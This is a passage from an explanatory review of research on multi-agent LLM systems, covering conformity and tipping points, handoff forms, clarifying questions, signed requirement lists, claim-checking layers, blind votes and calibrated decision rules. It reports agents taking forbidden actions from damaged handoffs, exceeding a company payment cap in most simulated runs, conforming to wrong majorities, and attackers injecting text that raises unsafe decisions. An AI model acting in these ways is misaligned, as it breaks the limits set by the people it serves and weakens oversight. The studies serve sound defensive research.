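With these values, the equation has three solutions. Two are stable, one at m = 0.98, where about 99% of the group supports A, and one at m = −0.87, where about 94% supports B. The third, m = −0.43, is the dividing line between them, so if B starts with more than about 72% of the agents, the group tends to stay with B, even though each agent leans towards A.

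A group can get stuck like this only if β is above 1 and the preference is weaker than a critical value:

h꜀ = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2, this is 0.27. With a preference of 0.3 instead of 0.2, the group would return to A from any starting point.

The formula predicted that groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested this on 20 pairs for each model by starting groups with 95% of the agents on the less preferred side. For most pairs, the formula correctly predicted whether the group would stay there or return to the preferred side.

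"Misalignment" here means a group departs from the opinion it would reach from an even split. It doesn't mean the opinion is wrong, and the choice between cats and dogs has no right answer. The set-up also encouraged conformity, since agents saw only a list of opinions and had to reply without giving reasons. Ni's model conformed to its peers far less often when it could see its own earlier answer, so agents that can see their previous views and check evidence may be harder to trap in this kind of misalignment.

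### Tipping points

A temporary disturbance can push a group from one stable state to the other. De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, and then removed them. In one experiment with Gemma 3 27B, 50 ordinary agents favoured gender self-identification over classification by biological sex. Adding 35 stubborn agents on the other side changed the group's position, and it did not change back after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn opponents had no lasting effect. For some opinion pairs, stubborn agents equal to less than 10% of the group were enough to cause a lasting change.

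The formulas also give a different tipping point for each direction. With the invented values above, it takes about 20 stubborn agents to move a group of 50 from A to B, but only three to move it back. Because agents respond to the opinions they see, a few very active stubborn agents could have the same effect as a larger number of less active ones.

These opinions had no correct answer to pull the group back. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, modelled groups choosing between a right and a wrong answer. Agents that disagree with the majority sometimes state its answer anyway, and sometimes then adopt it as their own. A small minority with the right answer can grow only if agents withhold their dissent less often than:

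c* = γ / (γ + a)

Here a is how often agents that state the majority's answer also adopt it privately, and γ is the net rate at which seeing dissent corrects agents. If γ is 0.3 and a is 0.2, a correct minority can grow as long as agents withhold dissent less than 60% of the time. In tests on nine models, discussion helped less the further a group's rate of withholding dissent was above its threshold. Telling agents to answer honestly increased the benefit of discussion, and making every agent conform almost eliminated it.

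### Useful conventions and harmful drift

Groups also need shared habits. Agents that write dates in the same format or use the same name for a file make fewer mistakes, and it often doesn't matter which format or name they choose. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) showed that such conventions can arise without anyone in charge.

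Groups of 24 agents played a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent remembered its last five turns but didn't know it belonged to a larger group. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama 3 models, the whole group had settled on one letter by the fifteenth round. Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

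Groups of agents sometimes favored one option even when single agents had no preference. In one test, Llama-3.1-70B agents choosing between Q and M picked M 50.8% of the time in their first turn, which is consistent with chance, but 56.3% of the time by their third. They responded differently to mirror-image histories, choosing M 85% of the time after failing with M and then Q, but Q only 45% of the time after failing with Q and then M. The small imbalance grew as agents met others that had already used M successfully. Testing agents one at a time, before they had any history, would not have revealed this bias.

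Once a group had a convention, committed agents could sometimes overturn it. They had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. Replacing the letter that agents favoured took more committed agents than replacing the other one, much as in De Marzo and colleagues' model. Llama-3.1-70B groups abandoned the less favoured letter even without committed agents.

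This instability does little harm when either letter would work equally well. Agreement makes a file name or an abbreviation correct, because its only purpose is to be shared. But agreement can't create a missing contact list or fix faulty code. Nor can it make the school trips in the earlier example "low-cost", because that depends on what the school can afford. Terms like this need regular checks against the facts or what people originally asked for, even when the agents use them consistently.

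Even an arbitrary convention can become a problem when people have to supervise the work. Reid and colleagues warn that compressed messages and specialised shorthand can make agents more efficient but harder for people to follow. A private abbreviation that saves two agents time may therefore stop a reviewer from noticing that they have changed the task.

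## Keeping messages tied to their sources

A faulty message does the least damage if it is caught before other agents build on it. A system can make the sender fill in fixed fields, let the receiver ask questions, preserve separate access to the original evidence, label each claim with its source, or check every claim before delivery. Fixed fields add almost no computation, while checking every claim can take several times as much computation as the work being checked.

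### Fixed fields for handoffs

A handoff form asks for the details that free text tends to drop. Sun and colleagues measured what such details are worth by repairing damaged handoffs. They took 64 handoffs, nearly all with a weakened blocker (an unresolved condition that forbids an action), and inserted the correct stop status, prerequisite, owner and fallback. Two executor set-ups then acted on each version, which gave 128 runs per row:

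| Fields restored | Executor recognised the blocker | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| All except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except the prerequisite | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| All except the owner | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| All except the fallback | 91.4% | 0.0% |

The stop status, which marks an action as forbidden for now, made the most difference. Leaving out any other single field did no immediate harm, but a later agent may still need it. For example, if a message marks an action as forbidden but leaves out who can approve it, the agent that receives it will stop but won't know whom to ask.

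This is the most a form could achieve, because Sun and colleagues knew the correct values and also replaced the recommended action with the safe one. In practice, the sending agent has to fill in the form, and it can't enter what it has overlooked or hasn't worked out. Liu tried a structured ledger, which didn't solve this problem even with more space. At 600 characters, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.95 out of 5 with the ledger and 2.48 with an ordinary note. A form can also mislead, as the approval fields in Ma and colleagues' simulated business may have done.

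Notes are more clearly useful when the sender already has the information. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), coding agents took over interrupted tasks with either structured notes from their predecessor or only the code. With the notes, three successor models used 42% to 60% fewer tokens and solved 1.1 to 10.5 percentage points more tasks. The notes therefore mainly saved the successors from rediscovering what their predecessors had already learned. The best format depended on which model took over, and structured notes were not consistently better than ordinary summaries or a raw log.

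Fixed fields can also keep out unwanted influence. A form with no field for written reasons would have blocked most of the slant that agents passed on in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*. But the receiver needs those reasons to find mistakes in the earlier judgement.

### Safe actions based on damaged records

Sun and colleagues also changed the executor's instructions while leaving the 64 handoffs as they were. Telling the executor to check for visible authorisation before acting cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. Stricter wording, a simulated permission lookup and an instruction to request human approval each cut forbidden actions to zero. The new instructions changed only how this executor used the handoffs, 95.3% of which were still damaged.

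Suppose a handoff describes security approval for a vendor summary as a formality. An executor with the new instruction asks for approval instead of sending the file, so it passes a test of its final action. But the claim that approval is a formality stays in the record. If another agent without that instruction later uses the record to send the file to a second recipient, it has little reason to ask for approval first.

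Even the first executor may not have understood the problem. With the milder instruction, executors recognised the blocker in 77.3% of runs but avoided the forbidden action in 98.4%. So in at least a fifth of runs, they acted safely without recognising why the other action was forbidden.

Correct answers can hide damaged evidence in the same way. In one test, Zhou and colleagues damaged evidence in their Flat layout, where the agent that makes the decision receives a good copy through a direct link. Every run succeeded, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted wrong evidence. Adding a check on the evidence eliminated these errors without changing the success rate. Testers have to score a record separately from the outcome if other agents will reuse it.

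### Questions back to the sender

Forms cover only the gaps their designer expected. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a less predictable fault. Orchestrators, the agents that hand out work, often added details to a user's question when rewriting it for another agent. Some of these details were wrong, so the second agent correctly answered a question the user hadn't asked. The second agent couldn't tell from the rewritten question alone which details came from the user.

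Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAsk*, tested whether agents can catch such faults by asking each other questions. They first labelled the faulty messages in 824 logs. Wrong content, such as an incorrect value, made up 36.8% of the faults, missing details 29.1%, and unclear references 27.3%. In the remaining 6.8%, the work had gone to an agent that couldn't do it.

Lin and colleagues then placed an extra model, the clarifier, at each handoff. It reads the message and its immediate context, then either lets the message through or asks one of the agents a short question. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to copy a stronger model's decisions about when, whom and what to ask. Further training rewarded questions that resolved the issue and penalised repeated ones.

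They added the clarifier to four multi-agent systems running on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, and tested them on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. The small clarifier raised average accuracy by 3.29 to 3.45 percentage points, depending on the system. GPT-5 in the same role raised it by 4.40 to 4.69 points. These are the costs for one of the systems on school mathematics:

| Clarifier | Accuracy | Extra time | Extra cost |
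|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.26% | – | – |
| Trained Qwen3-4B | 94.86% | 8% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.62% | 18% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 95.10% | 29% | 34% |

The paper's headline claim is an accuracy gain of up to 4.69% with less than 10% extra time and cost. The accuracy figure appears to be for GPT-5, and the time and cost figure for the small model.

GPT-4o-mini achieved most of GPT-5's gain here, even though it was questioning other copies of itself, so the benefit didn't depend on a stronger model. The gains on this test are not much larger than the variation between runs. The full results are better evidence, because both the small clarifier and GPT-5 improved every system on every benchmark.

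One question was enough 82.5% of the time for missing details, 75.4% for wrong content, 58.3% for unclear references and 49.5% for work sent to the wrong agent. But "enough" only means that no further question was needed, which the training rewarded, so some answers may still have been wrong.

Few experiments seem to have tested agents questioning each other, but studies of agents questioning users show what can go wrong. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models and found that agents given ambiguous tasks made changes before asking anything in 38.8% of 495 runs. On clear tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped to ask an unnecessary question in 17.3% of runs, and Gemini 3 Flash in 2.6%. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, success levelled off as agents asked more questions, and a smaller share of the questions had an available answer.

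A bad answer to an agent's question can do more harm than no answer. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) collected 609 questions from agents that operate a computer for simulated users. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about one the user had already stated. Of the simulated users' answers, 9% contradicted the task, and runs with such an answer scored 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others. In one case, the agent asked four simulated users which year they meant. They answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. When given the original request, the agent asked no question and succeeded.

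An agent that has summarised a document and no longer has it in context is in a similar position to these users. It will probably answer questions about the document, but it may have to guess. Questions are therefore more useful if the sender can still look at its evidence.

### A second route to the evidence

Access to the evidence helps the agent that writes a handoff as well as the one that reads it. Liu found that GPT-6.1 Sol's later notes stated 47% of a game's rules correctly when it wrote them from the complete record of earlier attempts, and 24% when it wrote them from the previous note and one attempt. The notes written from the full record weren't longer, but the model had much more to read, and those runs cost several times as much.

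A cheaper arrangement is to return to the evidence only when a message fails a check. Zhou and colleagues tested this in a study of 1,098 runs with two kinds of protection:

- Execution-side protection resends a message that didn't arrive and ignores duplicates, so that resending an order doesn't place it twice.
- Evidence protection checks whether a message contains the evidence that the task requires. If the evidence is incomplete or inconsistent, it fetches it again without repeating any action that the agents have already completed.

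Without protection, 106 runs failed. Execution-side protection, which resends messages and ignores duplicates, fixed 67.9% of them. Evidence protection, which checks evidence and fetches it again, fixed the other 32.1%, with no overlap. When a message went missing or arrived twice, execution-side protection raised success from 0% to 100%. It did little for damaged evidence, because resending a damaged message repeats the damage. Evidence protection raised success from 55.6% to 100% when evidence was incomplete, and from 50.0% to 100% when its identifying details were wrong.

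In the more difficult forum tasks, evidence protection raised the success rate from 44.4% to 77.8% when evidence was incomplete and from 33.3% to 77.8% when it was altered. The agents had the same success rate when there was no fault, so the protection undid the harm from the fault but didn't correct the agents' own mistakes.

Fetching the evidence again works only if the new copy avoids the fault. Zhou and colleagues tested this by making the same fault reach more and more of the system. The table shows how many of 18 runs succeeded, with both protections combined in the "protected" columns:

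| What the fault reached | Sequential, unprotected | Sequential, protected | Flat, unprotected | Flat, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first evidence handoff | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| The handoff and the newly fetched evidence | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Every route to the evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the protection detected bad evidence but could only replace it with more bad evidence. Flat still succeeded because its direct link was intact. When the fault reached that link too, no good copy was left. A backup therefore offers little protection if it reads from the same faulty store as the original, however many copies it makes.

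Fetching evidence only after a failed check, rather than every time, also saved two web requests in each fault-free run (13% to 15% of the total) without lowering the success rate. But the check needs a definition of complete evidence, which is easier to write for a product order than for an open-ended research question.

### Provenance tags that a program can check

A provenance tag records who produced a claim and on what evidence. It is most useful if a program can verify it, because an agent can invent a source as easily as a fact. Chen and colleagues built a system that does this for a user's requirements:

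1. The agent that reads the request lists each requirement as an exact quotation, together with a rule that a program can test. For example, it might quote "no more than 30 days" and add the rule that the number of days must be at most 30.
2. A program deletes every item whose quotation does not appear in the request.
3. The program signs the list with a cryptographic code, which no longer matches if anyone changes the list.
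4. When other agents have made a decision, a program checks the signature and tests the decision against every rule. The agents get one chance to repair a violation, after which the system stops.

Chen and colleagues tested this on artificial tasks, mainly with the small model Qwen3-8B. When an attacker tried to change or override a requirement, signed lists cut the rate of unsafe decisions from 69.4% to 9.0%. The program caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a language model checking the same runs caught 59.0%.

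A signature protects only what the first agent wrote down. When the researchers supplied a perfect list of requirements, the remaining unsafe decisions disappeared, so they came from mistakes the first agent made in writing the list. An attacker can cause such mistakes by getting misleading text to the first agent before the list is signed, and the system then protects a wrong list. Such text raised unsafe decisions from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B, and from 16.7% to 97.2% with Gemma-4-12B.

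Stricter checks before signing stopped all of these attacks, but with Qwen3-8B they also blocked 45.8% of harmless requests. The share of harmless requests that ended in a correct decision fell by only 8.3 percentage points, so most of the blocked requests would apparently have failed anyway. These results are a best case because the researchers designed the checks after seeing the attacks.

There is less reason to use signed lists against accidental errors. Without an attacker, two other models made unsafe decisions more often with signed lists than with ordinary structured messages. The rates were 11.1% compared with 2.8% for GPT-OSS-20B, and 16.7% compared with 8.3% for Gemma. The study did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. Signing can also stop a run when an intermediate agent has only reworded the list.

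### Checking a message claim by claim

Xie and colleagues designed a more thorough safeguard alongside their model of how errors spread. It is a layer of software that intercepts every message between agents and keeps a record of where each claim came from:

1. GPT-4o-mini splits the message into claims small enough to check separately.
2. A small classifier compares each claim with those already confirmed. It marks the claim as confirmed if it follows from them, contradicted if it conflicts with them, and unknown otherwise.
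3. A policy determines what happens to unknown claims. The Speed policy passes them on with a label saying that they are uncertain. Balanced verifies those from influential agents, such as one that combines the others' work. Strict verifies all of them.
4. To verify a claim, the layer looks up evidence in a knowledge base and asks GPT-4o-mini to judge it. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the claim stays unknown and keeps its label.
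5. If any claim is contradicted, the layer holds the whole message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it.
6. After a limited number of attempts, the layer removes any claim that is still contradicted. Claims that are still unknown go through with a high-risk label, but the layer doesn't add them to the confirmed record.

In the school trip example, the confirmed record might give a ticket price of £16 for each of sixty pupils. An agent writes that there are sixty pupils, that tickets cost £6, and that the café takes group bookings. The first claim is confirmed, the second is contradicted, and the third is unknown. The layer sends the message back because of the price, so the budget agent never sees the £6 figure.

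The classifier in step 2 was less accurate overall than GPT-4o-mini (71.2% compared with 78.8%), but it was less likely to mark unsupported claims as confirmed, which is the error that matters most here. It did so for only 2.3% of unsupported claims, compared with 20.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

Xie and colleagues tested the layer in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph by planting one false claim in each run. They compared it with self-reflection, in which each agent reviews its own message before sending it, and with AGrail, a guard that replaces a whole message if it judges it unsafe. "Contained" is the share of runs in which the planted claim did not corrupt the final product:

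| Method | Contained | Contained with a usable result | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 0.32 | 0.32 | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 0.79 | 0.11 | 19,902 | 99 |
| Speed | 0.89 | 0.88 | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 0.93 | 0.91 | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 0.94 | 0.93 | 57,610 | 218 |

Self-reflection probably did badly because an agent that reviews its own message has no new evidence. AGrail stopped most of the planted claims, but it usually also prevented the agents from finishing the task. Because the layer worked on single claims, it could remove the false one and keep the rest of the message.

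Speed, the policy that used the fewest tokens, provided most of the benefit. Strict used 2.7 times as many tokens, but its containment rate was only five percentage points higher. Containment was weaker for some disguises, however. When the planted claim looked like an instruction to comply with, Speed contained it in only 58.3% of LangGraph runs, compared with 85.8% for Balanced, which verified more claims. Verifying more claims did not help when the planted claim looked like a security warning, which all three policies contained in 76.7% of LangGraph runs.

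Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the layer one at a time, using the Strict policy:

| Version | Contained | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without splitting messages into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 |
| Without detection | 14.4% | 14,708 |
| Without blocking | 3.1% | 34,991 |
| No layer | 2.2% | 7,365 |

Detecting the planted claim without blocking it was almost useless. This used nearly five times as many tokens as having no layer, but the claim still reached the other agents, and they kept using it. Logging warnings that nobody reads would probably be no more effective.

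These tests favoured the layer because the planted errors directly contradicted known facts and the researchers had built the knowledge base themselves. In ordinary work, many claims may have no reliable source, so more would stay unknown. Speed would pass them on with a label, and Strict would use tokens trying to verify them without reaching a verdict. Mistakes in the confirmed record could also do lasting harm. If the layer had confirmed the £6 ticket first, it would treat the correct price as a contradiction and send it back.

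The layer also cannot detect a missing claim. In the first version of the school trip, "Reduced group price available" was true but incomplete, so even the Strict policy would let it through. To find the missing condition, the planning agent would need a required field for restrictions, an answer from the research agent, or the museum's own page.

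## Keeping judgements independent before a group decides

When a group of agents has no source to check an answer against, their agreement may be the only evidence that the answer is right. Agreement is stronger evidence if the agents reached it separately, so most remedies for false consensus delay or weaken the agents' influence on each other. The easiest is to collect every agent's answer before any agent reads another's. These remedies don't help with mistakes that agents share because of similar training. Addressing those requires different models or outside evidence.

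### Blind answers first

A blind vote reduces conformity because agents can't see the majority's answer and move towards it. It also records the agents' disagreements, which quickly disappear once they start discussing.

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven providers judge whether 600 short programs were correct. The judges, which included GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first voted blind. They then read each other's verdicts with short excerpts of the reasoning, and voted again, for three rounds. These are the results for the 291 programs on which every judge gave a readable verdict every time:

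| | Blind vote | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous verdicts | 39.5% | 99.3% |
| Majority right | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| Wrong majorities | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong and unanimous | 8 | 22 |

After the discussion, the votes gave no sign of which verdicts were wrong. In the blind vote, disagreement was only a weak warning. At least one judge had objected to 16 of the 24 wrong verdicts, but the judges had also split on most of the programs they got right. The figures imply that about 9% of split verdicts were wrong, compared with 7% of unanimous ones. The size of the split was more informative. Across all 600 programs, the majority was right in 65.3% of 4–3 votes and 85.5% of the others, so a system should store the vote count as well as the verdict.

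The 291 programs were easier than average, since the judges' unreadable replies, most of them from one model, were concentrated on contested programs.

Much of the new agreement didn't depend on the other judges. When Shu asked the judges to take a careful second look without showing them any other verdict, unanimity rose from 43.2% to 83.6%, about 80% of the rise in a full debate. Asking agents to reconsider their positions is common advice, and Reid and colleagues list it as a way to interrupt conformity. But it can also erase disagreement, so each agent's first vote is the one worth keeping.

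An outside check also works best on the first vote. Shu ran each program on a fifth of its tests and replaced one judge's vote with the result. With seven judges, one vote can change the majority only if the count is 4–3. Replacing each judge in turn gave 2,037 trials. On the blind first votes, the replacement corrected the verdict in 8 trials, all from the same two programs, and never made a correct verdict wrong. After one round of discussion, it didn't change any verdicts.

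A system can instead let a check overrule the whole group, but the check then has to find wrong verdicts without using the votes. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) studies when a minority should overturn the majority after a debate. According to Shu, a model in that study that read the full debate was right in only 42.7% of its reversals, while a more cautious trained filter was right in 81.2%.

### Who speaks first

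If agents speak in turn, only the first one answers independently. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) measured the effect of speaking order in *When Order Matters*, using groups of one stronger and two weaker agents. They used ten pairings of models and about 800 exam questions, with four rounds per debate. When the two sides would have answered differently alone and the group settled on one of those answers, it chose the stronger agent's answer 79.8% of the time if that agent spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last.

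The effect on accuracy was much smaller, at 68.8% compared with 66.4%. Either order beat the stronger agent alone, which scored 62.3%.

Varying the order keeps the same agent from always having this advantage, but some agent still speaks first on every question. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) addresses this with "All-Agents Drafting", in which every agent writes its own solution before the discussion starts. This improved accuracy on common-sense questions, most clearly when the group then decided by a simple or ranked vote.

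Later speakers sometimes have the advantage. In *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), agents planned a trip together, and when their preferences conflicted, the group accepted later speakers' proposals more often. Later speakers already knew what the others wanted, whereas the first speaker's successful proposals mostly came after it had asked. The effect of speaking order can also fade. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six orders of three agents and found that order shifted attitudes early on, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks.

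### An assigned dissenter

Agents are more likely to conform to a unanimous group. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) tested models against scripted peers that all gave the same wrong answer, then added one peer with a different wrong answer. Conformity fell, mainly in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, which were the most susceptible. Since the dissenter was also wrong, it must have reduced conformity by breaking the unanimity.

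The majority in that test was wrong by design, so weakening it was unlikely to do harm. In regular use, a dissenter will also argue against correct majorities, and agents may believe it. When Shu showed the judges random verdicts with stock justifications, 89.5% of the judges' changes were towards the majority shown.

Xu and colleagues came closest to measuring the harm an assigned dissenter can do. They told some agents to be less agreeable. In groups where the stronger agent spoke last, this instruction raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points when given to that agent, but lowered it by 2.4 points when given to the two weaker ones. Resistance helps if the agent that resists is more likely to be right. Whoever assigns the dissenter can't count on that, so it seems safer to let the dissenter raise objections but not vote.

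### A shorter shared history

Reid and colleagues recommend shortening the conversation history that agents can see, because agents give an answer more weight as more messages repeat it. The evidence for this is weaker, since 93% of the rise in unanimity in Shu's experiment came in the first round, before there was much history to cut.

Which messages the system cuts may matter more than how many. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) reports better accuracy with small Qwen2.5 models when the system passes on only the messages that differ most from each other and from the majority. This keeps repeated majority answers from crowding out a minority's answer, but it also gives the minority's answer extra prominence when it is wrong.

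### Disagreement that agents don't state

A blind vote records what agents think before a discussion. Mansuri and colleagues also tracked the agents' views during the discussion to test their prediction that a correct minority can grow only if agents rarely withhold dissent.

Five agents act as a hiring panel and have to choose the candidate with more points in their favour. They all read a briefing that lists three points for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents also have private notes with one point for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so each of them sees four points for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger. But if all five agents have such notes, their combined evidence favours the stronger candidate by 11 points to 8. In other versions of the task, one to three agents have enough extra evidence to start with the right answer.

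In each of three rounds, an agent makes a public recommendation and may share one note. In response to a separate query, it gives a private answer that no other agent sees. An agent counts as withholding dissent if its most recent private answer opposed the visible majority and it now publicly sides with that majority.

Mansuri and colleagues ran 120 of these tasks with nine models and three sets of instructions. The first set told agents that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement", the second gave no guidance on this, and the third told them to defer to the group unless they were certain. Withholding increased from the first set to the third, and discussion helped less as withholding increased. The same pattern appeared on two other benchmarks, but not clearly on a third, in which agents had to combine facts from several documents.

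To test whether withholding was the cause, the researchers replaced what four of the models said in public. Forcing every agent to side with the majority almost eliminated the benefit, while showing each agent's private answer increased the benefit only for GPT-4o-mini. In the other three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, public and private answers already matched. A secret ballot after the discussion would have revealed little in those models, because the agents had also adopted the majority's answer privately.

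The term "withholding" is therefore misleading for much of what the study counted. In the reasoning models, the shared evidence usually supported the majority, and the agents' private answers had also changed. Some of these agents may have found the incomplete evidence convincing.

Discussion also helped more when reasoning before answering was switched off or set to its lowest level, in all six models that Mansuri and colleagues compared. The reasoning models tended to share only the notes that supported their own choice, so the panel often lacked the evidence it needed.

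### A named reason for every claim

Agents can also agree on an answer for incompatible reasons, and a vote still counts each of them as support. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives a medical example in which three agents all recommend the drug atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat, but each explains its effect by a different mechanism, and no two of the explanations can both be true.

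They had three agents running on Qwen 2.5 72B debate medical questions from two sets. For agents that gave the same answer, they matched each step of one agent's explanation with the closest step in another's. They measured how similar the steps were, from 0 to 1 in practice, and how often they contradicted each other:

| Questions and method | Similarity before and after debate | Contradictions before and after |
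|---|---|---|
| MedQA, ordinary debate | 0.801 → 0.787 | 10.4% → 3.5% |
| MedQA, named reasons | 0.835 → 0.912 | 11.7% → 9.8% |
| MedThink-Bench, ordinary debate | 0.801 → 0.769 | 14.4% → 5.4% |
| MedThink-Bench, named reasons | 0.836 → 0.914 | 13.7% → 12.7% |

After an ordinary debate, the explanations contradicted each other less but became slightly less alike, which Wang and Yang call the consistency illusion. The evidence for the fall in contradictions is the weaker of the two, because it excludes the questions on which no majority emerged, about 15% of the total. The fall could disappear if those were counted.

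In the "named reasons" version, agents have to use a fixed format that pairs each *claim*, a single statement that could turn out to be false, with a *ground*, a named fact, mechanism or guideline that supports it. During the debate, agents take a *stance* on a specific claim by another agent, and if they disagree, they have to name a ground of their own. They may change their answer only if they see a better ground or find a factual error in their own reasoning. This rule is meant to stop agents from adopting an answer without examining the case for it.

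The format made the explanations more alike than ordinary debate did, by 1.4 to 2.0 standard deviations, a very large effect, and used only about 9% more tokens. But the format almost guarantees similar text, because agents fill in the same fields and refer to each other's claims. The measure also doesn't test whether the explanations are right, and similar explanations can share the same error. The more practical benefit is that a person or a program can check a named guideline, just as they can check a provenance tag.

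### Acting only when one answer is left

A system can also accept that agreement is unreliable and measure how far to trust it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B debate multiple-choice questions. A program then decided whether to act on the result:

1. Each agent gives a probability for every possible answer, and the program averages them.
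2. The program has already done this for n held-out questions with known answers. Each of these gets a score of 1 minus the average probability of the right answer, so a high score means that the agents gave the right answer little credit.
3. The program sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the share of questions on which the user accepts losing the right answer, such as 5%. Call this score q.
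4. For a new question, the program keeps every answer with an average probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If one answer is left, the system acts on it. If several are left, a person receives the list and decides. If none is left, a person reviews the whole question.

Suppose three agents have discussed whether a museum opens on a bank holiday Monday, when it is in fact closed:

| | Open all day | Open in the morning | Closed |
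|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Second agent | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Third agent | 70% | 6% | 24% |
| Average | 80% | 7% | 13% |

In a vote, every agent would choose the same wrong answer. With 19 held-out questions and an α of 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th score is 0.88, the threshold is 1 − 0.88 = 12%. "Closed" stays on the list with 13%, so two answers are left and a person decides. If the third agent had given "closed" only 15%, the average for "closed" would have been 10%, below the threshold, and the system would have acted on the wrong answer.

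The method guarantees that the right answer is on the list with a probability of at least 1 − α. It assumes that the new question and the held-out ones are exchangeable, so the new question could just as well have been any of the 20. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the right answer passes the threshold. This coverage guarantee holds even if the agents' probabilities are inaccurate, but poor probabilities make the lists longer.

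The guarantee covers the lists on average over all questions. It doesn't mean that 95% of the answers the system acts on are right, or that the rate holds in every subject. It can fail if the questions change over time, or if someone replaces a model without recalibrating. It also applies only to a round chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a system that stops as soon as one answer is left.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 4,158 exam questions in eight subjects, most with ten options. The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions. After three rounds of discussion, they unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of those 1,963 (23.9%), even though they saw only a summary of the previous round each time. Including questions they had agreed on from the start, they unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 586.

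With α at 5%, the method held back 480 of those 586 wrong answers (81.9%). It also held back 31.9% of the 3,434 unanimous right answers, or about 1,100. About 70% of the unanimous answers it would have sent to people were therefore right. About 4% of the unanimous answers it let through were wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers.

The results varied greatly by subject:

| Subject | Wrong unanimous answers held back | Right unanimous answers held back |
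|---|---|---|
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| Health | 88.1% | 69.3% |
| Chemistry | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% |

The method distinguished agreement on right answers from agreement on wrong ones well in chemistry and physics, but hardly at all in law. In law, the agents were often so sure of a wrong answer that they gave the right one almost no probability. The threshold had to fall to 0.3% to keep the right answer on the list 95% of the time, and the lists averaged 6.9 of the ten options, which would save a reviewer little work. In mathematics, where the agents were usually right, the threshold was 26%, and the method missed most of the few wrong agreements.

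A much simpler rule, acting only when the top answer averaged at least 95%, did about as well. It held back 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and 26.8% of the right ones. The more elaborate method adds the guarantee and the list of alternatives.

Both rules can be applied only after the debate, which takes 12 model calls per question with three agents answering in four rounds. Skipping the discussion would be quicker, but it would have lowered accuracy here. In engineering, the majority was right 67.6% of the time before discussion and 80.0% after, though DeepSeek-R1 reached 78.3% by reconsidering alone.

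The method's larger drawback is the time it requires from people. A version that stopped as soon as one answer was left would have passed about 37% of all questions to people, and 93.8% of law questions.

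## Checking the whole system against the original goal: tests, rollback and human approval

Agents can communicate clearly and vote independently but still fail to produce what people asked for. Some requirements apply only to the combined result, so checking each agent separately can't show whether the system has met them.

### Five permitted payments and one broken limit

Ma and colleagues built another simulated business to study this problem. A customer contacts five service agents in turn during one quarter. Each agent may make one compensation payment of up to $20 without asking anyone. The five payments could therefore total $100, but the company's handbook caps the total at $40 per customer per quarter.

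In one run, earlier payments of $15, $20 and $5 had already used up the cap. The billing agent read the $40 total and paid another $10. The service recovery agent read the new total of $50 and paid another $15. A check on each payment separately would have passed all five, because none exceeded $20, but the customer received $65 in total.

The agents broke the cap in this way in 47 of 60 runs (78.3%), and each of the ten models did so at least twice in its six runs. The simulation gave them strong reasons to do this. Looking up earlier payments used time that counted against their targets, paying compensation raised the customer satisfaction score, and no software enforced the cap.

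Knowing the earlier total wasn't enough to keep agents under the cap. In 68.8% of the runs that went over, the agent that crossed the cap already had that total in its context. Only 12.5% of these agents had searched for the policy, and only one mentioned the cap.

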